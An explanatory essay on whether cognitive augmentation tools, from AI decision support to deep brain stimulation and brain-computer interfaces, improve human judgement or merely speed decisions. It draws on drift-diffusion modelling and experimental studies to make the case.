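# Does cognitive augmentation improve human judgement or only speed up decisions?

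## How to tell a better decision from a faster one

Cognitive augmentation is any tool or intervention meant to improve a person's ability to perceive, reason or decide. Some of it works directly with the brain. Deep brain stimulation sends current through electrodes implanted in a chosen region, and a brain-computer interface turns brain activity into a signal that a computer can use. More of it is software. Decision-support software gathers facts, ranks options or recommends one while a person formally decides, and chatbots now do much the same in conversation.

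"More capable" might mean that people judge better, that they reach the same choices sooner, or that they act on aims and conclusions that came from the tool. The distinction matters most when the consequences fall on somebody else, such as a patient or a defendant. If a tool only saves time, any reasons for trusting the decision-maker still hold. If it changes the choice, someone has to show that the new choice is better. If it changes what the person is trying to achieve, even a long record of accurate decisions doesn't settle whose decisions they were. That person is still accountable for them, which means having to explain them and bear the consequences.

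### Where the hope comes from

In the spring and summer of 1957 the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider kept a log of his working hours. Licklider (1960) reported in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. For example, he wanted to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise. He spent several hours converting their results to a common measure, and then saw what he needed to know in a few seconds. He wanted computers to do this kind of preparation, while people would, "at least in the early years", set the goals and judge the results.

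Two years later the engineer Douglas Engelbart gave the idea its present name. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) described increased capability as a mixture of several things, including "speedier solutions" and "better solutions". Combining them did no harm when launching a research programme, but it makes tools harder to evaluate, because a tool can produce faster solutions without better ones and still count as a success.

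### Four results, and the baseline that separates them

Engelbart illustrated his report with an imaginary architect who works at a screen and gives orders to a computer, his "clerk". The clerk computes that a window will reflect strong sunlight onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. This example can be extended slightly to show four results that a tool can have.

- The same choice sooner. The architect reads a distance off the screen that he would otherwise have measured by hand, and puts the wall where he would have put it anyway.
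- A different choice that serves his own aims better. He never wanted to blind drivers, so he moves the window.
- A different choice that serves aims he did not have. The software lists layouts by building cost, and he takes the one at the top, although cost was never high among his priorities.
- A worse choice. Somebody has entered the survey data wrongly, and he gives up a sound design for one that does not suit the slope.

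The cases look the same to an onlooker, who sees an architect with a computer produce a plan. To tell them apart, the onlooker needs an unassisted baseline, which records what the same person, or a comparable one, decides without the tool and how long that takes. The baseline shows whether the choice changed. If the task has a known right answer, it also shows whether the change was helpful, turning a wrong decision right, or harmful, turning a right decision wrong. Distinguishing the architect's window from his cheap layout also requires a record of what he cared about beforehand (his prior values), which few experiments collect.

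*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) gets a baseline in the usual way, with a design called the judge-advisor system. The participant commits to a first answer, sees the machine's advice, and then gives a final answer. When the first answer already matches the advice, researchers can't tell whether the person relied on the machine or simply agreed with it, as von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) point out in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*. A high rate of agreement between doctors and their software, for example, is therefore weak evidence that the doctors rely on it.

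In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) counted helpful and harmful changes of answer across ten datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions on tasks that ranged from diagnosing skin lesions to spotting deepfakes. The AI disagreed with the person and was right in 21% of all cases, and people adopted its answer in 34% of those. It disagreed and was wrong in 13%, and people kept their own correct answer in 80% of those. Per hundred decisions, that is roughly seven helpful changes and two or three harmful ones. In another fourteen, the person's answer stayed wrong even though the AI had shown them the right one.

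Their formula for accuracy with advice makes the bookkeeping exact. Let h be the person's unassisted accuracy and m the machine's, and suppose that the two err independently. Let r be the share of correct contrary advice that the person follows, and w the share of wrong contrary advice. Subtracting h from the accuracy with advice leaves

gain = (1 − h) · m · r − h · (1 − m) · w

which is helpful changes minus harmful ones. In one of the datasets people classified book reviews with 88% accuracy and the AI with 84%, so about 10 decisions in a hundred were open to help and 14 to harm. In another, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews did little better than a coin flip, at 51%, while the AI reached 87%; there the figures are 43 and 7. Someone who followed every piece of advice would lose four points on the books and gain thirty-six on the hotels. The same habit of deference is a mistake in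 one place and good sense in the other, which is why "do people trust the machine too much?" has no general answer.

The judge-advisor design, which asks people for an answer before showing them advice, could itself produce some of the stubbornness that Berger and colleagues found, because people may defend an answer they have just committed to. Repeated use of the software could also shift the estimates people give before seeing its advice, as von Felten and colleagues realised in their study of 46 people sorting imaginary patients into colds, influenza and dengue fever. A separate group that never uses the tool avoids this problem, but the comparison is then between different people.

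Berger and colleagues also simulated a procedure that keeps the baseline in daily use. A person and the AI judge each case separately, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. This beat ordinary advice in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. The tie-breakers sided with a correct AI 71% of the time, twice the rate at which people accepted correct advice. They were worse at stopping its errors, rejecting wrong answers only 47% of the time, but the AI was right far more often than wrong. The procedure needs a second person for between a fifth and a half of all cases, which would add substantially to the work of hospital staff.

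### Better than the person, worse than the machine

A person's decisions with a machine can be compared with those of the person alone or the machine alone. Researchers call it complementarity when the two together decide better than either does alone. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) measures it as joint accuracy minus the higher of the two separate accuracies. Even without complementarity, a tool can help a person decide much better than they would alone.

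People working with AI commonly do better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two would do alone. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. In the smaller set of comparisons that also tested the AI by itself, the combination fell 0.35 standard deviations short of whichever did better alone. The same researchers found a shortfall of 0.23 standard deviations in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), which mostly covered older, non-generative systems.

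The 0.53 average combines gains in speed with gains in accuracy, so it can't show that AI improves judgement. To put every experiment on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues reversed the sign of measures such as completion time and error rate, so that a positive score always meant better performance. Making the same choice in half the time therefore raises the average, as does making fewer mistakes. The largest body of evidence on the subject still mixes the two, as Engelbart did sixty-four years earlier. The paper acknowledges as a limitation that gains in speed and accuracy are not equivalent for practical decisions.

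### The drift-diffusion model

Psychologists use the drift-diffusion model to separate speed from accuracy. Roger Ratcliff proposed it in 1978, building on methods that statisticians developed during the Second World War for deciding when to stop collecting data. For example, a person might watch a cloud of moving dots and have to say whether it drifts left or right. At each moment, they get a little noisy evidence. The model represents the decision as a running total that starts at zero, moves up with evidence for one answer and down with evidence for the other, and ends when it reaches a threshold at +a or −a.

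Two quantities do most of the work. The drift rate, v, is the average speed at which the total moves towards the correct answer. According to Gupta, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Substrates of the Drift-Diffusion Model in Brain Disorders*, it rises with the quality of the evidence and with training. The decision threshold, a, is the amount of evidence a person needs before committing to a choice, and people lower it when an experimenter tells them to hurry. With the noise set to 1, the formulas that Srivastava and Leonard (2014) state in *Collective Decision-Making in Ideal Networks* become

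chance of a correct choice = 1 / (1 + exp(−2va))

mean decision time = (a / v) · tanh(va)

The second follows from the first. If P is the chance of being correct, the total ends on average at aP − a(1 − P), which equals a · tanh(va). The total climbs at an average speed of v, so dividing by v gives the average time.

| Change | Drift v | Threshold a | Accuracy | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
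| Unassisted | 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Threshold halved | 1 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| Drift doubled | 2 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| Drift doubled, threshold halved | 2 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.19 |

Halving the threshold makes decisions hastier: they take less than a third of the time, but errors rise from 12 in a hundred to 27. Doubling the drift improves judgement, raising accuracy to 0.98, and also shortens the decision to 0.48 units of time because good evidence reaches the threshold sooner. Someone who kept the original drift and lowered the threshold to about 0.75 would decide just as quickly, but with an accuracy of 0.82. A study that reports only how long people took therefore cannot distinguish better judgement from haste.

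The last row of the table is worth keeping in mind when reading about real tools. The tool doubles the quality of the evidence, but its user asks for half as much evidence before deciding, so accuracy is unchanged and the whole benefit goes into speed. How people use better evidence depends on their workload, their instructions, and how much they mind being wrong, none of which the mathematics determines.

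A low threshold is sometimes sensible. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues show in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making* that a single threshold maximises the number of correct answers per unit of time, and that it can be a low one. Suppose that moving from one case to the next takes one extra unit of time. The careful decider in the table then produces 0.50 correct answers per unit of time and the hasty one 0.59. The hasty policy is therefore better for sorting parcels, but it would be terrible for sorting patients. The model doesn't account for this difference unless someone specifies how much an error matters.

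Response time also includes the time a person takes to read the question before deciding and to carry out the response afterwards. *The EZ diffusion model provides a powerful test of simple empirical effects* treats this non-decision time as a shift in the whole distribution of response times. A device that shortens only this time is the clearest case of speeding up a choice without changing it. Over a longer period, faster decisions are harder to separate from different ones. Licklider admitted that the problems he attempted had depended, to an embarrassing extent, on whether the clerical work was feasible. Plotting his graphs for him would not have changed what any graph showed, but it might well have changed which graphs he thought worth plotting.

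### When the tool gives one answer a head start

So far the running total has started at zero. A recommendation that appears before a person has weighed the evidence may move the starting point towards the recommended answer. *Cognitive Agency Surrender* (2026) proposes that habitual use of fluent AI moves people's starting point so close to acceptance that they need very little further evidence to accept.

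The error formula for a shifted start in *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes* (2016) shows that a head start towards a tool's recommendation can lower accuracy. Suppose the unassisted person from the table starts with the total halfway to the recommended answer. When the tool is right, accuracy rises from 0.88 to 0.97 and the time falls to 0.44. When it is wrong, accuracy drops to 0.64. If the tool's mistakes are unrelated to the person's own evidence, it must be right more than about 73% of the time for the head start to improve accuracy. With a tool that is right 60% of the time, the person decides in 0.58 units instead of 0.76 and is correct in 84% of cases instead of 88%, but probably feels well supported.

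This kind of failure is called automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, separates errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong instruction, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. The judge-advisor design detects errors of commission much more readily because it presents advice on every case. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* notes that high workload, complex tasks and time pressure all make the bias more likely. Organisations most want time-saving tools under these same conditions.

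*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), an experiment with 290 people, shows how easily a shift of this kind escapes notice. Participants saw sets of sixteen words and judged whether a particular theme was present. Some had no help. Some saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, either alone or with further explanation. Others could explore the evidence with the AI's help but received no recommendation. People who saw only the recommendation decided fastest, in 28.9 seconds on average, compared with 48.5 for those who explored the evidence without one. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, so by the usual measures of speed and accuracy, recommendations seemed to save time without making decisions worse.

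All three groups that saw recommendations became readier to report a theme than the unaided group, while the group that explored without a recommendation did not differ significantly from the unaided group. Benk and Miller call this a lower threshold for evidence, but they mean the criterion in signal detection theory, which measures a lean towards one answer. In the drift-diffusion model, it resembles a shifted starting point more than a smaller boundary separation (a). Knowledge of the task improved people's ability to tell real themes from false ones but did not protect them from this lean towards reporting a theme.

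It is less clear that the shift was bad than the title suggests. Unaided participants were strongly reluctant to say yes, and the recommendations removed only part of that reluctance. Errors in a word puzzle hurt nobody, but Benk and Miller modelled the task on a forensic analyst searching files for a suspect, where a wrong yes can accuse an innocent person and a wrong no can let a guilty one go. How many errors of one kind to accept to avoid the other is a question of values. Recommendations that change this balance partly settle that question without anyone having decided it, and a measure of overall accuracy will not show the change.

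### What the model cannot judge

The drift-diffusion model describes quick choices between two options, so applying it to a judge or a military planner is an analogy. Even for quick choices, the model is incomplete. *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects that cannot be explained by the diffusion model* concerns effects of hurrying that a change of threshold alone does not reproduce. A deeper limit is that researchers must specify the correct answer beforehand, because drift means movement towards that answer. When a person is deciding what to aim at, there may be no correct answer. Researchers can therefore use the model to distinguish haste from better evidence, but not to distinguish a person's own aims from borrowed ones.

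Enthusiasts for augmentation sometimes say that it will carry people beyond their prior values, which can mean at least three things. One is that it helps people find better ways to pursue the same ends, as when the architect moves his window because he has learned what one of his existing values requires.

Better judgement may also mean that people revise their goals through their own reflection. Engelbart's architect uses the computer to follow each future occupant through a working day, watching how the doors swing and where the light falls. Suppose he comes away caring about the cleaners, whom he had never considered. The tool helped cause the change by showing him something, and he can explain the reason in his own words. In *A Beautiful Mind*, the physician Koon (2025) argues for tools of roughly this kind, calling them "pre-conclusive". They supply evidence, objections and simulated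 outcomes, but leave the user to weigh moral and social considerations and reach the conclusion.

The tool may instead supply the goal. The architect took the first item in a list ranked by cost, though nobody had persuaded him that cost matters most. In Koon's account of how this could spread, developers optimise a system for a narrow criterion, it beats people on that criterion, and its success becomes the argument for relying on it more. Other considerations drop out of the decision, and eventually nobody checks whether they are missing. Every change recorded as helpful would then be a real improvement by the standard the tool supplied.

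There is no sharp line between reflecting on one's aims with a tool's help and substituting the tool's aims for one's own, and no experiment cleanly separates the two. One rough test is whether the person still holds the new aim after learning why the tool suggested it and spending some time away from the tool. An aim substituted by a sufficiently persuasive tool might also pass. Still, the test requires evidence that accuracy scores do not contain, and a study cannot apply it without having recorded people's priorities before they used the tool.

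Philosophers and lawyers, whatever their theory of responsibility, usually hold someone responsible for a decision only if that person had both control and knowledge. Control means a real ability to decide otherwise. Knowledge means understanding well enough what they were doing and what was likely to follow. A tool can weaken either condition even when the person still signs off on the decision.

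## Patients whose brain stimulation changes how fast they decide

Deep brain stimulation (DBS) allows an unusually direct test of whether a tool improves decisions, because a clinician can switch the device off and test the same person again an hour later. A pulse generator under the skin sends electrical pulses to electrodes in the brain day and night, usually at more than a hundred pulses a second. Most patients have Parkinson's disease, in which cells that produce the chemical messenger dopamine die and movement becomes slow and stiff. Less often, doctors use DBS for severe depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) after other treatments have failed.

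Switching the stimulation off doesn't give a clean baseline, though. Herz, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *Subthalamic control of impulsive actions*, point out that when stimulation stops, patients with Parkinson's slow down, feel uncomfortable and may start to tremble, all of which can affect their answers in a test of judgement. The "off" condition shows how a patient decides just after losing a treatment, which may differ from how the same patient decided before the operation.

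### Faster answers with the same number of errors

Widge, Zorowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Deep brain stimulation of the internal capsule enhances human cognitive control*, tested 14 patients, twelve with depression and two with OCD. The electrodes were in the ventral internal capsule, which carries fibres from the prefrontal cortex to deeper structures. The patients had received stimulation for between six months and seven years.

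On each trial, the patients saw three digits and pressed the key for the one that differed from the other two. In an easy trial such as 020, the answer is 2, and the 2 is in second place, above its own key. In a hard trial such as 233, the answer is also 2, but the 2 is in first place, and the 3s are tempting because 3 is also a valid key. A photograph, sometimes a disturbing one, appeared behind the digits as a further distraction. Psychologists use such tasks to measure cognitive control, the ability to hold back an automatic response and follow a less obvious rule.

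Patients took 224 milliseconds longer on hard trials than on easy ones. With stimulation on, they answered 34 milliseconds faster on average, in both easy and hard trials. They made errors on 1.74% of trials with stimulation on and 1.69% with it off, so Widge and colleagues concluded that patients had not sped up by sacrificing accuracy.

The error rates are weaker evidence for this than they look. Patients had practised until they got more than 90% right, and in roughly 2,000 trials per condition they made about 35 errors with the current on and 34 with it off. If the decision itself took about 600 milliseconds, then by the drift-diffusion formulas given earlier, a 5% lower threshold would save the whole 34 milliseconds and raise the error rate only from 1.7% to 2.1%. That is seven or eight extra errors in 2,000 trials, which would be hard to detect in an experiment of this size. The calculation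 is rough because the formulas describe a choice between two options and this task had three.

A second task gives better evidence that stimulation doesn't simply make patients hasty. Minutes later, patients chose between an easy job for a small reward and a harder one, with more key presses, for a larger but uncertain reward. The nine patients in this analysis took about 66 milliseconds longer to choose with stimulation on, and all nine slowed down. A treatment that lowered the threshold for every decision should have made them faster. Their key presses were no quicker either, so the 34 milliseconds probably didn't come from faster finger movements. Widge and colleagues interpret the slowing as extra deliberation. They may be right, but the choice had no correct answer, and people also take longer when they find it harder to tell which option they prefer.

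Every patient did the tasks first with the current on and then, after at least an hour's rest, with it off. Practice can't explain why they were 34 milliseconds slower in the second session, because it would have made them faster. Fatigue could explain it, but the reward task is evidence against that, because patients chose faster in the second session and pressed keys at the same rate. A separate group who repeated the digit task with no change in stimulation also got neither faster nor slower.

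Expectation is harder to exclude because the patients and staff knew when the stimulator was off, and people who depend on a device may expect to do worse without it. The hour's wait is also a problem. Animal studies suggest that the brain rebounds when long-running stimulation stops, and Widge and colleagues expected this to amplify the difference between the conditions. Some of the 34 milliseconds may therefore reflect slowing caused by withdrawal, not a gain from treatment.

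The result is statistically very strong, but mainly for these 14 people. The statistical model used 3,785 trials and allowed each patient a different overall speed, but it estimated a single effect of stimulation for everyone. We can therefore be less confident that the effect would hold in other patients than the tiny p-value suggests.

A gain of 34 milliseconds is too small to justify brain surgery by itself. The researchers were interested in it as a clue to how the treatment relieves depression, and the results were mixed. How much a patient sped up did not predict how far they had recovered. Among the eight patients with usable recordings, a change in theta waves, a slow rhythm in the prefrontal cortex, did predict recovery, but those whose theta rose most under stimulation had improved least.

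### A brake on hasty choices

Stimulating another region, the subthalamic nucleus, affects decisions differently. This nucleus, the usual target in Parkinson's disease, receives fast, direct signals from the frontal cortex. When two responses compete, these signals increase its activity, and it briefly holds back movement while more evidence comes in. In the drift-diffusion model, this is a temporary rise in the decision threshold. High-frequency stimulation makes the nucleus less responsive to the cortex, which eases the stiffness and slowness of Parkinson's but also makes the nucleus less able to hold back movement.

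People normally slow down when two options are hard to separate. Frank, Samanta and colleagues (2007), in *Hold your horses*, found that patients under stimulation did not, and even sped up on these high-conflict choices. Dopamine medication did not change this, but it did make patients worse at learning from decisions that turned out badly.

By weakening the brain's brake on responses, stimulation also makes habits harder to suppress. *Effects of deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus* (Jahanshahi, 2013) describes an experiment in which patients had to say digits at random in time with a tone. With stimulation on, they slipped into ordinary counting more often. In another test, patients saw colour words printed in ink of a different colour and had to name the ink colour. They made more errors with stimulation on. Results are less consistent when patients must cancel a movement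 they have already begun to prepare. Several experiments found that stimulation helped, and others found that it hurt.

*Subthalamic nucleus deep brain stimulation induces impulsive action* (Pote, Torkamani and colleagues, 2016) examined time pressure without conflict between options. Twelve patients with Parkinson's judged whether a cloud of dots was drifting left or right. Before each trial, they saw an on-screen instruction to be fast or accurate. Half the patients began with stimulation on and half with it off, which avoids the fixed order of the internal-capsule experiment. Twelve healthy people did the task twice for comparison.

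| Group and instruction | Current on, or first session | Current off, or second session |
|---|---|---|
| Patients, be fast | 485 ms, 11.9% errors | 671 ms, 7.8% errors |
| Patients, be accurate | 602 ms, 3.6% errors | 705 ms, 4.5% errors |
| Healthy group, be fast | 402 ms, 6.7% errors | 405 ms, 4.3% errors |
| Healthy group, be accurate | 463 ms, 2.6% errors | 462 ms, 2.5% errors |

When told to hurry, patients answered 185 milliseconds sooner with stimulation on but made about 50% more errors. Using a drift-diffusion model, Pote and colleagues found a lower decision threshold under stimulation when patients were told to be fast, and no reliable change when they were told to be accurate. Because each trial included about three seconds of cues and pauses, patients gave roughly 15 correct answers a minute with or without stimulation.

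The rise in errors is less certain than the fall in the threshold. The healthy group, who had no electrodes, also made more errors in their first session than in their second, and the patients' rise was not significantly larger than that difference. The fitted threshold is better evidence because it is based on response times as well as errors.

Pote and colleagues call the result impulsive action, but it could also be read as the return of an ordinary ability that patients could no longer use as safely. With the current off, patients asked to hurry barely did so, and their threshold hardly moved. With it on, they lowered their threshold when asked to hurry, as healthy people do. Their evidence was poorer than the healthy group's (their estimated drift rate was lower), so the same willingness to hurry led to more mistakes.

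Comparisons of patients with the stimulator on and off could still reflect how ill they feel when it is off. Herz and colleagues describe experiments that avoid this problem by stimulating in short bursts, so that each session includes trials with and without stimulation. Patients normally waited for more evidence when the dots were hard to read. Stimulation between 400 and 500 milliseconds after the dots appeared removed this extra caution, but stimulation at other times did not. In a later experiment, bursts around the time the dots appeared changed how soon patients responded, and bursts several hundred milliseconds later changed how fast they moved. The two effects were unrelated. These results are the best evidence that stimulation changes the decision as well as the movement used to report it.

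*Hyperdirect projections from the supplementary motor area mediate subthalamic stimulation effects* (Meyer, Albares and colleagues, 2026) is the newest on-off comparison and reports the same pattern in a simpler task. Nineteen patients had to press a button when they saw a diamond and hold still when they saw a cross. With stimulation on, they were faster but wrongly pressed on 9.3% of the crosses, compared with 7.1% with it off. Thirteen patients made more of these errors, five made fewer and one did not change. The increases in speed and errors were both larger in patients whose stimulation reached more of the fibres between the subthalamic nucleus and a frontal area that prepares movement, although the link with speed did not hold in cross-validation. If the two effects share a pathway, the settings that most help a patient start moving may also make it hardest for them to hold back.

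### Hastier, but less inclined to gamble

Compulsive gambling, shopping and eating mostly improve after surgery, although one might expect them to become more common if stimulation makes people hasty. These impulse-control disorders affect up to about a quarter of medicated patients with Parkinson's. Herz and colleagues attribute the improvement to lower doses of dopamine medication, which doctors can prescribe once stimulation has relieved the stiffness. The medication makes people more sensitive to possible gains and less sensitive to possible losses.

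A comparison with patients who did not have surgery supports this explanation. *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* (2026) describes a study that followed both groups for twelve months and found no significant long-term difference in the severity of these disorders. Lower medication largely accounted for the early improvement after surgery. Some patients develop a new disorder after the operation, probably because the electrode is misplaced or doctors have not cut the medication enough. So although the fall in gambling is good for patients, it isn't evidence that the current improves self-control.

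In one experiment, brain stimulation made patients more cautious about risk. In *Modeling impulsivity and risk aversion in the subthalamic nucleus* (2024), Voon, Manssuer and colleagues had 15 patients with Parkinson's look at a playing card and decide whether to bet that the next would be higher. Patients bet less often on trials in which the researchers stimulated the right subthalamic nucleus for one second during the decision.

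Stimulation did not change the threshold in this experiment. The evidence seemed to drift more towards declining the bet, although the conventional statistical test for a change in drift was not significant. Stimulation can thus make people quicker to commit in one task and more reluctant to take a risk in another. Whether betting less was wiser depends on the odds and on how much a patient minds losing, so the experiment shows that stimulation changed patients' choices but not that it improved them. However, patients whose active contact lay lower in the nucleus, nearer the parts concerned with emotion, tended to bet more under stimulation.

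### When stimulation changes what a patient wants

Stimulation changes what a few patients want. The best-documented change is hypomania, which brings elevated mood, more energy and greater risk-taking. Voon and colleagues cite rates of up to 4% after stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus for Parkinson's and 30% after the same treatment for OCD, in which surgeons target the part of the nucleus involved in emotion. Doctors can often end the hypomania by lowering the voltage, reducing dopamine medication or moving the stimulation to a higher contact on the electrode.

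*Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value* (Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu, 2017) discusses a 70-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's who became hypersexual after subthalamic stimulation and insisted on sexual gratification from his partner. Once satisfied, he returned to his normal self and realised that he could not control urges he did not want. Because his view of his behaviour had not changed, he could still judge whether relief from Parkinson's was worth this side effect.

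Pugh and colleagues contrast him with a patient whom stimulation leaves apathetic. This patient might want to continue the treatment because they no longer care about what it has taken from them. Stimulation would then have changed the values the patient uses to judge the treatment, and Pugh and colleagues give such a preference much less weight, especially if the patient says something different when the stimulation is off. They raise the same concern about someone who becomes hypersexual under stimulation and approves of it.

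They judge whether a value is a person's own by how well it fits with that person's other values and rational beliefs over time. Even a large change can pass this test, as Scrooge's does in *A Christmas Carol*. He stops being a miser because the ghosts show him that he will die alone and despised, which he already thought a bad way to end, so he can explain the change by something he cared about before.

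Nyholm and O'Neill reject this appeal to the past. They hold that a person's true self depends on the present, so someone who has had OCD for decades may be more themselves without it, even if that fits badly with their life story. Pugh and colleagues reply that a person can have a long history of compulsive hand-washing and have hated it throughout, so staying true to their past values doesn't require keeping their past symptoms. They also argue that if only the present counts, a new value can be checked only against the person's other values at that moment, which the stimulation may have changed too.

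The reply works for the hand-washer but is less convincing for people whose illness has shaped their values for most of their lives. Pugh and colleagues accept that someone with long-standing anorexia might authentically value being extremely thin, because they have built a coherent character around it. If stimulation removed that value, the recovered state could be inauthentic by their test. The example shows that a value can be a person's own and still be bad for them, but Pugh and colleagues do not conclude that doctors should withhold treatment, since a better life may matter more than an authentic one.

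In one respect, a new wish is easier to test when it comes from stimulation rather than software, because the patient can spend time with the current off and see whether the wish remains. Pugh and colleagues recommend that patients reflect on changes with the current on and off. But an electrode doesn't provide reasons that the patient could examine and reject, as a chatbot or a ghost can, so any reasons the patient gives for the wish may have come after it.

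How often any of this happens is uncertain. *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality* (Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues, 2018) responds to a review by Gilbert and colleagues, who found that only 12.5% of first-hand studies gave significant evidence of a link between DBS and changes in personality or the sense of self. None of the eight studies that investigated this had a control group. Gilbert and colleagues also suggested that the current may not cause such changes directly. A patient who can suddenly move again may struggle to adjust to a new social life or show psychiatric symptoms that Parkinson's had hidden.

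Pugh and colleagues accept that the personality changes are rare and that philosophers have given them more attention than their frequency warrants, but they doubt that better trials will settle the cause. Symptom relief and personality change often appear together and disappear together when the current stops. This would happen whether stimulation changed personality directly or by relieving the illness. To separate the two, researchers would need patients who had improved just as much by other means, but patients usually receive DBS only after other treatments have failed. Pugh and colleagues add that a distressing change needs attention whatever caused it.

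### Responsibility for acts under stimulation

That last point is right about the patient's care, but the cause of the behaviour matters more when it has harmed someone else. A man might start gambling away his family's savings after surgery. If he had always wanted to gamble and the treatment only made him able to get to the casino, the choice is his. But if the stimulation created the craving, it is doubtful whether he could control it and whether the voltage was set properly.

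Responsibility usually requires control and knowledge, and stimulation can affect them differently. Judging by the results on haste, patients keep a good deal of control. In the dots experiment, patients under stimulation were accurate when told to be accurate, so a patient who knows that hurrying is risky can often choose to slow down. Herz and colleagues give the example of someone with poor balance who gets up too quickly from a chair. If that person fell, a doctor who had never mentioned the risk would be partly responsible.

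The 70-year-old man had less control over what he did under stimulation. But after the first episodes he knew how the stimulator affected him, so one could argue that he was responsible for leaving it on. That argument works for a drunk driver, who could have stayed sober. It is much weaker for someone whose alternative is advanced Parkinson's disease, and weaker still if he has asked his doctors to change the settings and they haven't.

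A patient who approves of a wish that stimulation created is the hardest case. He knows what he is doing and could stop if he wanted to, so he meets the usual conditions for responsibility, but the stimulation has changed whether he wants to stop. He should probably still have to explain his actions and repair the damage, but blaming his character for them seems unfair if they end when a nurse lowers the voltage. He is also poorly placed to decide whether the treatment should continue. A pill wears off before the patient has to decide about the next one, whereas a stimulator runs until somebody turns it down, so he makes that decision under its influence. Asking him both with the stimulator on and with it turned down is a sensible precaution, although the doctors would still have to decide which answer to follow if the two conflict.

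Laboratory results would do little to excuse any particular act. In 2013, Jahanshahi found no direct evidence that the loss of restraint in these tasks causes the psychiatric problems some patients develop, and Meyer and colleagues still describe it only as a possible contributor. On average, their 19 patients showed less restraint with the current on, but five showed more, and a lawyer who cited the average to defend one of those five would misdescribe the client.

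### Stimulators that adjust themselves

Newer, adaptive stimulators record activity in the region they stimulate and adjust the current in response. Most track beta waves, a rhythm that is abnormally strong in Parkinson's disease. In *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (2025), eight patients spent two weeks at home on a commercially available adaptive system and two weeks on continuous stimulation. They reported better overall well-being on the adaptive setting, and six chose to keep it. The patients knew which setting they were on, and the study did not test their decision-making.

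Beta waves are also involved in deciding. Herz and colleagues describe experiments in which patients waited for more evidence on trials where their beta activity dropped less steeply after the dots appeared. A device that suppresses beta to help someone walk may therefore also make them less cautious. When researchers tested adaptive stimulation on the dots task, it impaired patients' ability to slow down, as continuous stimulation did.

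Other frequencies may have the opposite effect. Almeida, Herz and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive trajectories in Parkinson's disease patients*, report an experiment in which stimulation at 4 pulses a second raised the decision threshold, whereas the usual 130 pulses a second lowers it. In another small experiment, 6 pulses a second improved working memory without making movement worse. If such results hold up, clinicians could adjust a patient's caution much as they now adjust tremor relief, and someone would have to decide how cautious the patient should be.

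Hardly anyone currently checks whether brain stimulation changes how fast patients decide. The large trials of adaptive stimulation have focused on movement, and none has shown an advantage for thinking or judgement. Almeida and colleagues note that standard cognitive tests do not routinely cover changes in decision-making after surgery. A clinic that adjusts a stimulator to steady a patient's walk may also change how long the patient thinks before acting, and have no record of the change.

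## Brain-computer interfaces for soldiers and for paralysed users

Stimulators change brain activity, but most brain-computer interfaces only record it, so any improvement in a decision has to come from how a computer uses the recording. Researchers at the University of Essex use brain signals to estimate how likely each person's answer is to be right, so that a group can give more weight to its better answers. Engineers who work with paralysed people use the signals to infer what someone is trying to do, so that a machine can help them do it.

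### Ten people looking for helmets

*Anytime collaborative brain–computer interfaces for enhancing perceptual group decision-making* (Bhattacharyya, Valeriani and colleagues, 2021) describes two tasks designed in consultation with the UK Ministry of Defence. In the first, ten people watched a video of a dark corridor, as a soldier on patrol would see it. Now and then a figure appeared in a doorway for a quarter of a second. Participants clicked one mouse button if it wore a helmet and the other if it wore a cap, then used the mouse wheel to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each participant saw 336 figures.

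Ten other people did the second task, in which a figure walked towards an outpost at night. They could wait for a better view, but quick correct answers earned more points and slow mistakes lost more. The points were converted to money at the end. If they waited too long, the figure vanished and the trial counted as an error. On average, individuals were right 79.9% of the time in the corridor task and 85.7% in the outpost task.

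The computer turns each click into a weighted vote in four steps.

1. It works out how long the person took. In the field nobody announces when a threat appears, so the software goes back through the video from the click until it finds a frame whose average colour differs sharply from the one before, and treats that as the moment the figure appeared. The average response time calculated this way was within a tenth of a second of the true one.
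2. It summarises the brain signals. Sixty-four electrodes on the scalp record an electroencephalogram (EEG), and the software keeps the second and a half before the click. It looks for mixtures of electrodes whose signals vary much more before right answers than before wrong ones, or the reverse, and reduces the recording to two numbers.
3. It estimates the chance that the answer is right. A random forest, which averages the output of 100 decision trees, combines the two numbers with the response time and, once the person has given it, the stated confidence. The researchers trained it on trials whose correct answers they knew and tested it on trials they had held back.
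4. It adds up the votes. A helmet counts as +1 and a cap as −1. The computer multiplies each vote by its estimated chance of being right, and the sign of the total is the group's answer.

Response time is useful in the third step because, as in the drift-diffusion model, a slow answer often means the evidence was poor. The brain signals add information too, since in the corridor task they differed between right and wrong answers for about half a second before the click. The difference was weaker in the outpost task, where the figure grew gradually, with no sudden event for the brain to respond to.

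Suppose one guard reports a helmet, with an estimated 90% chance of being right, and two report a cap, with 40% each. A majority vote gives "cap". The interface weights each report by its estimated chance of being right, which gives 0.9 for "helmet" and 0.8 for "cap", so its answer is "helmet".

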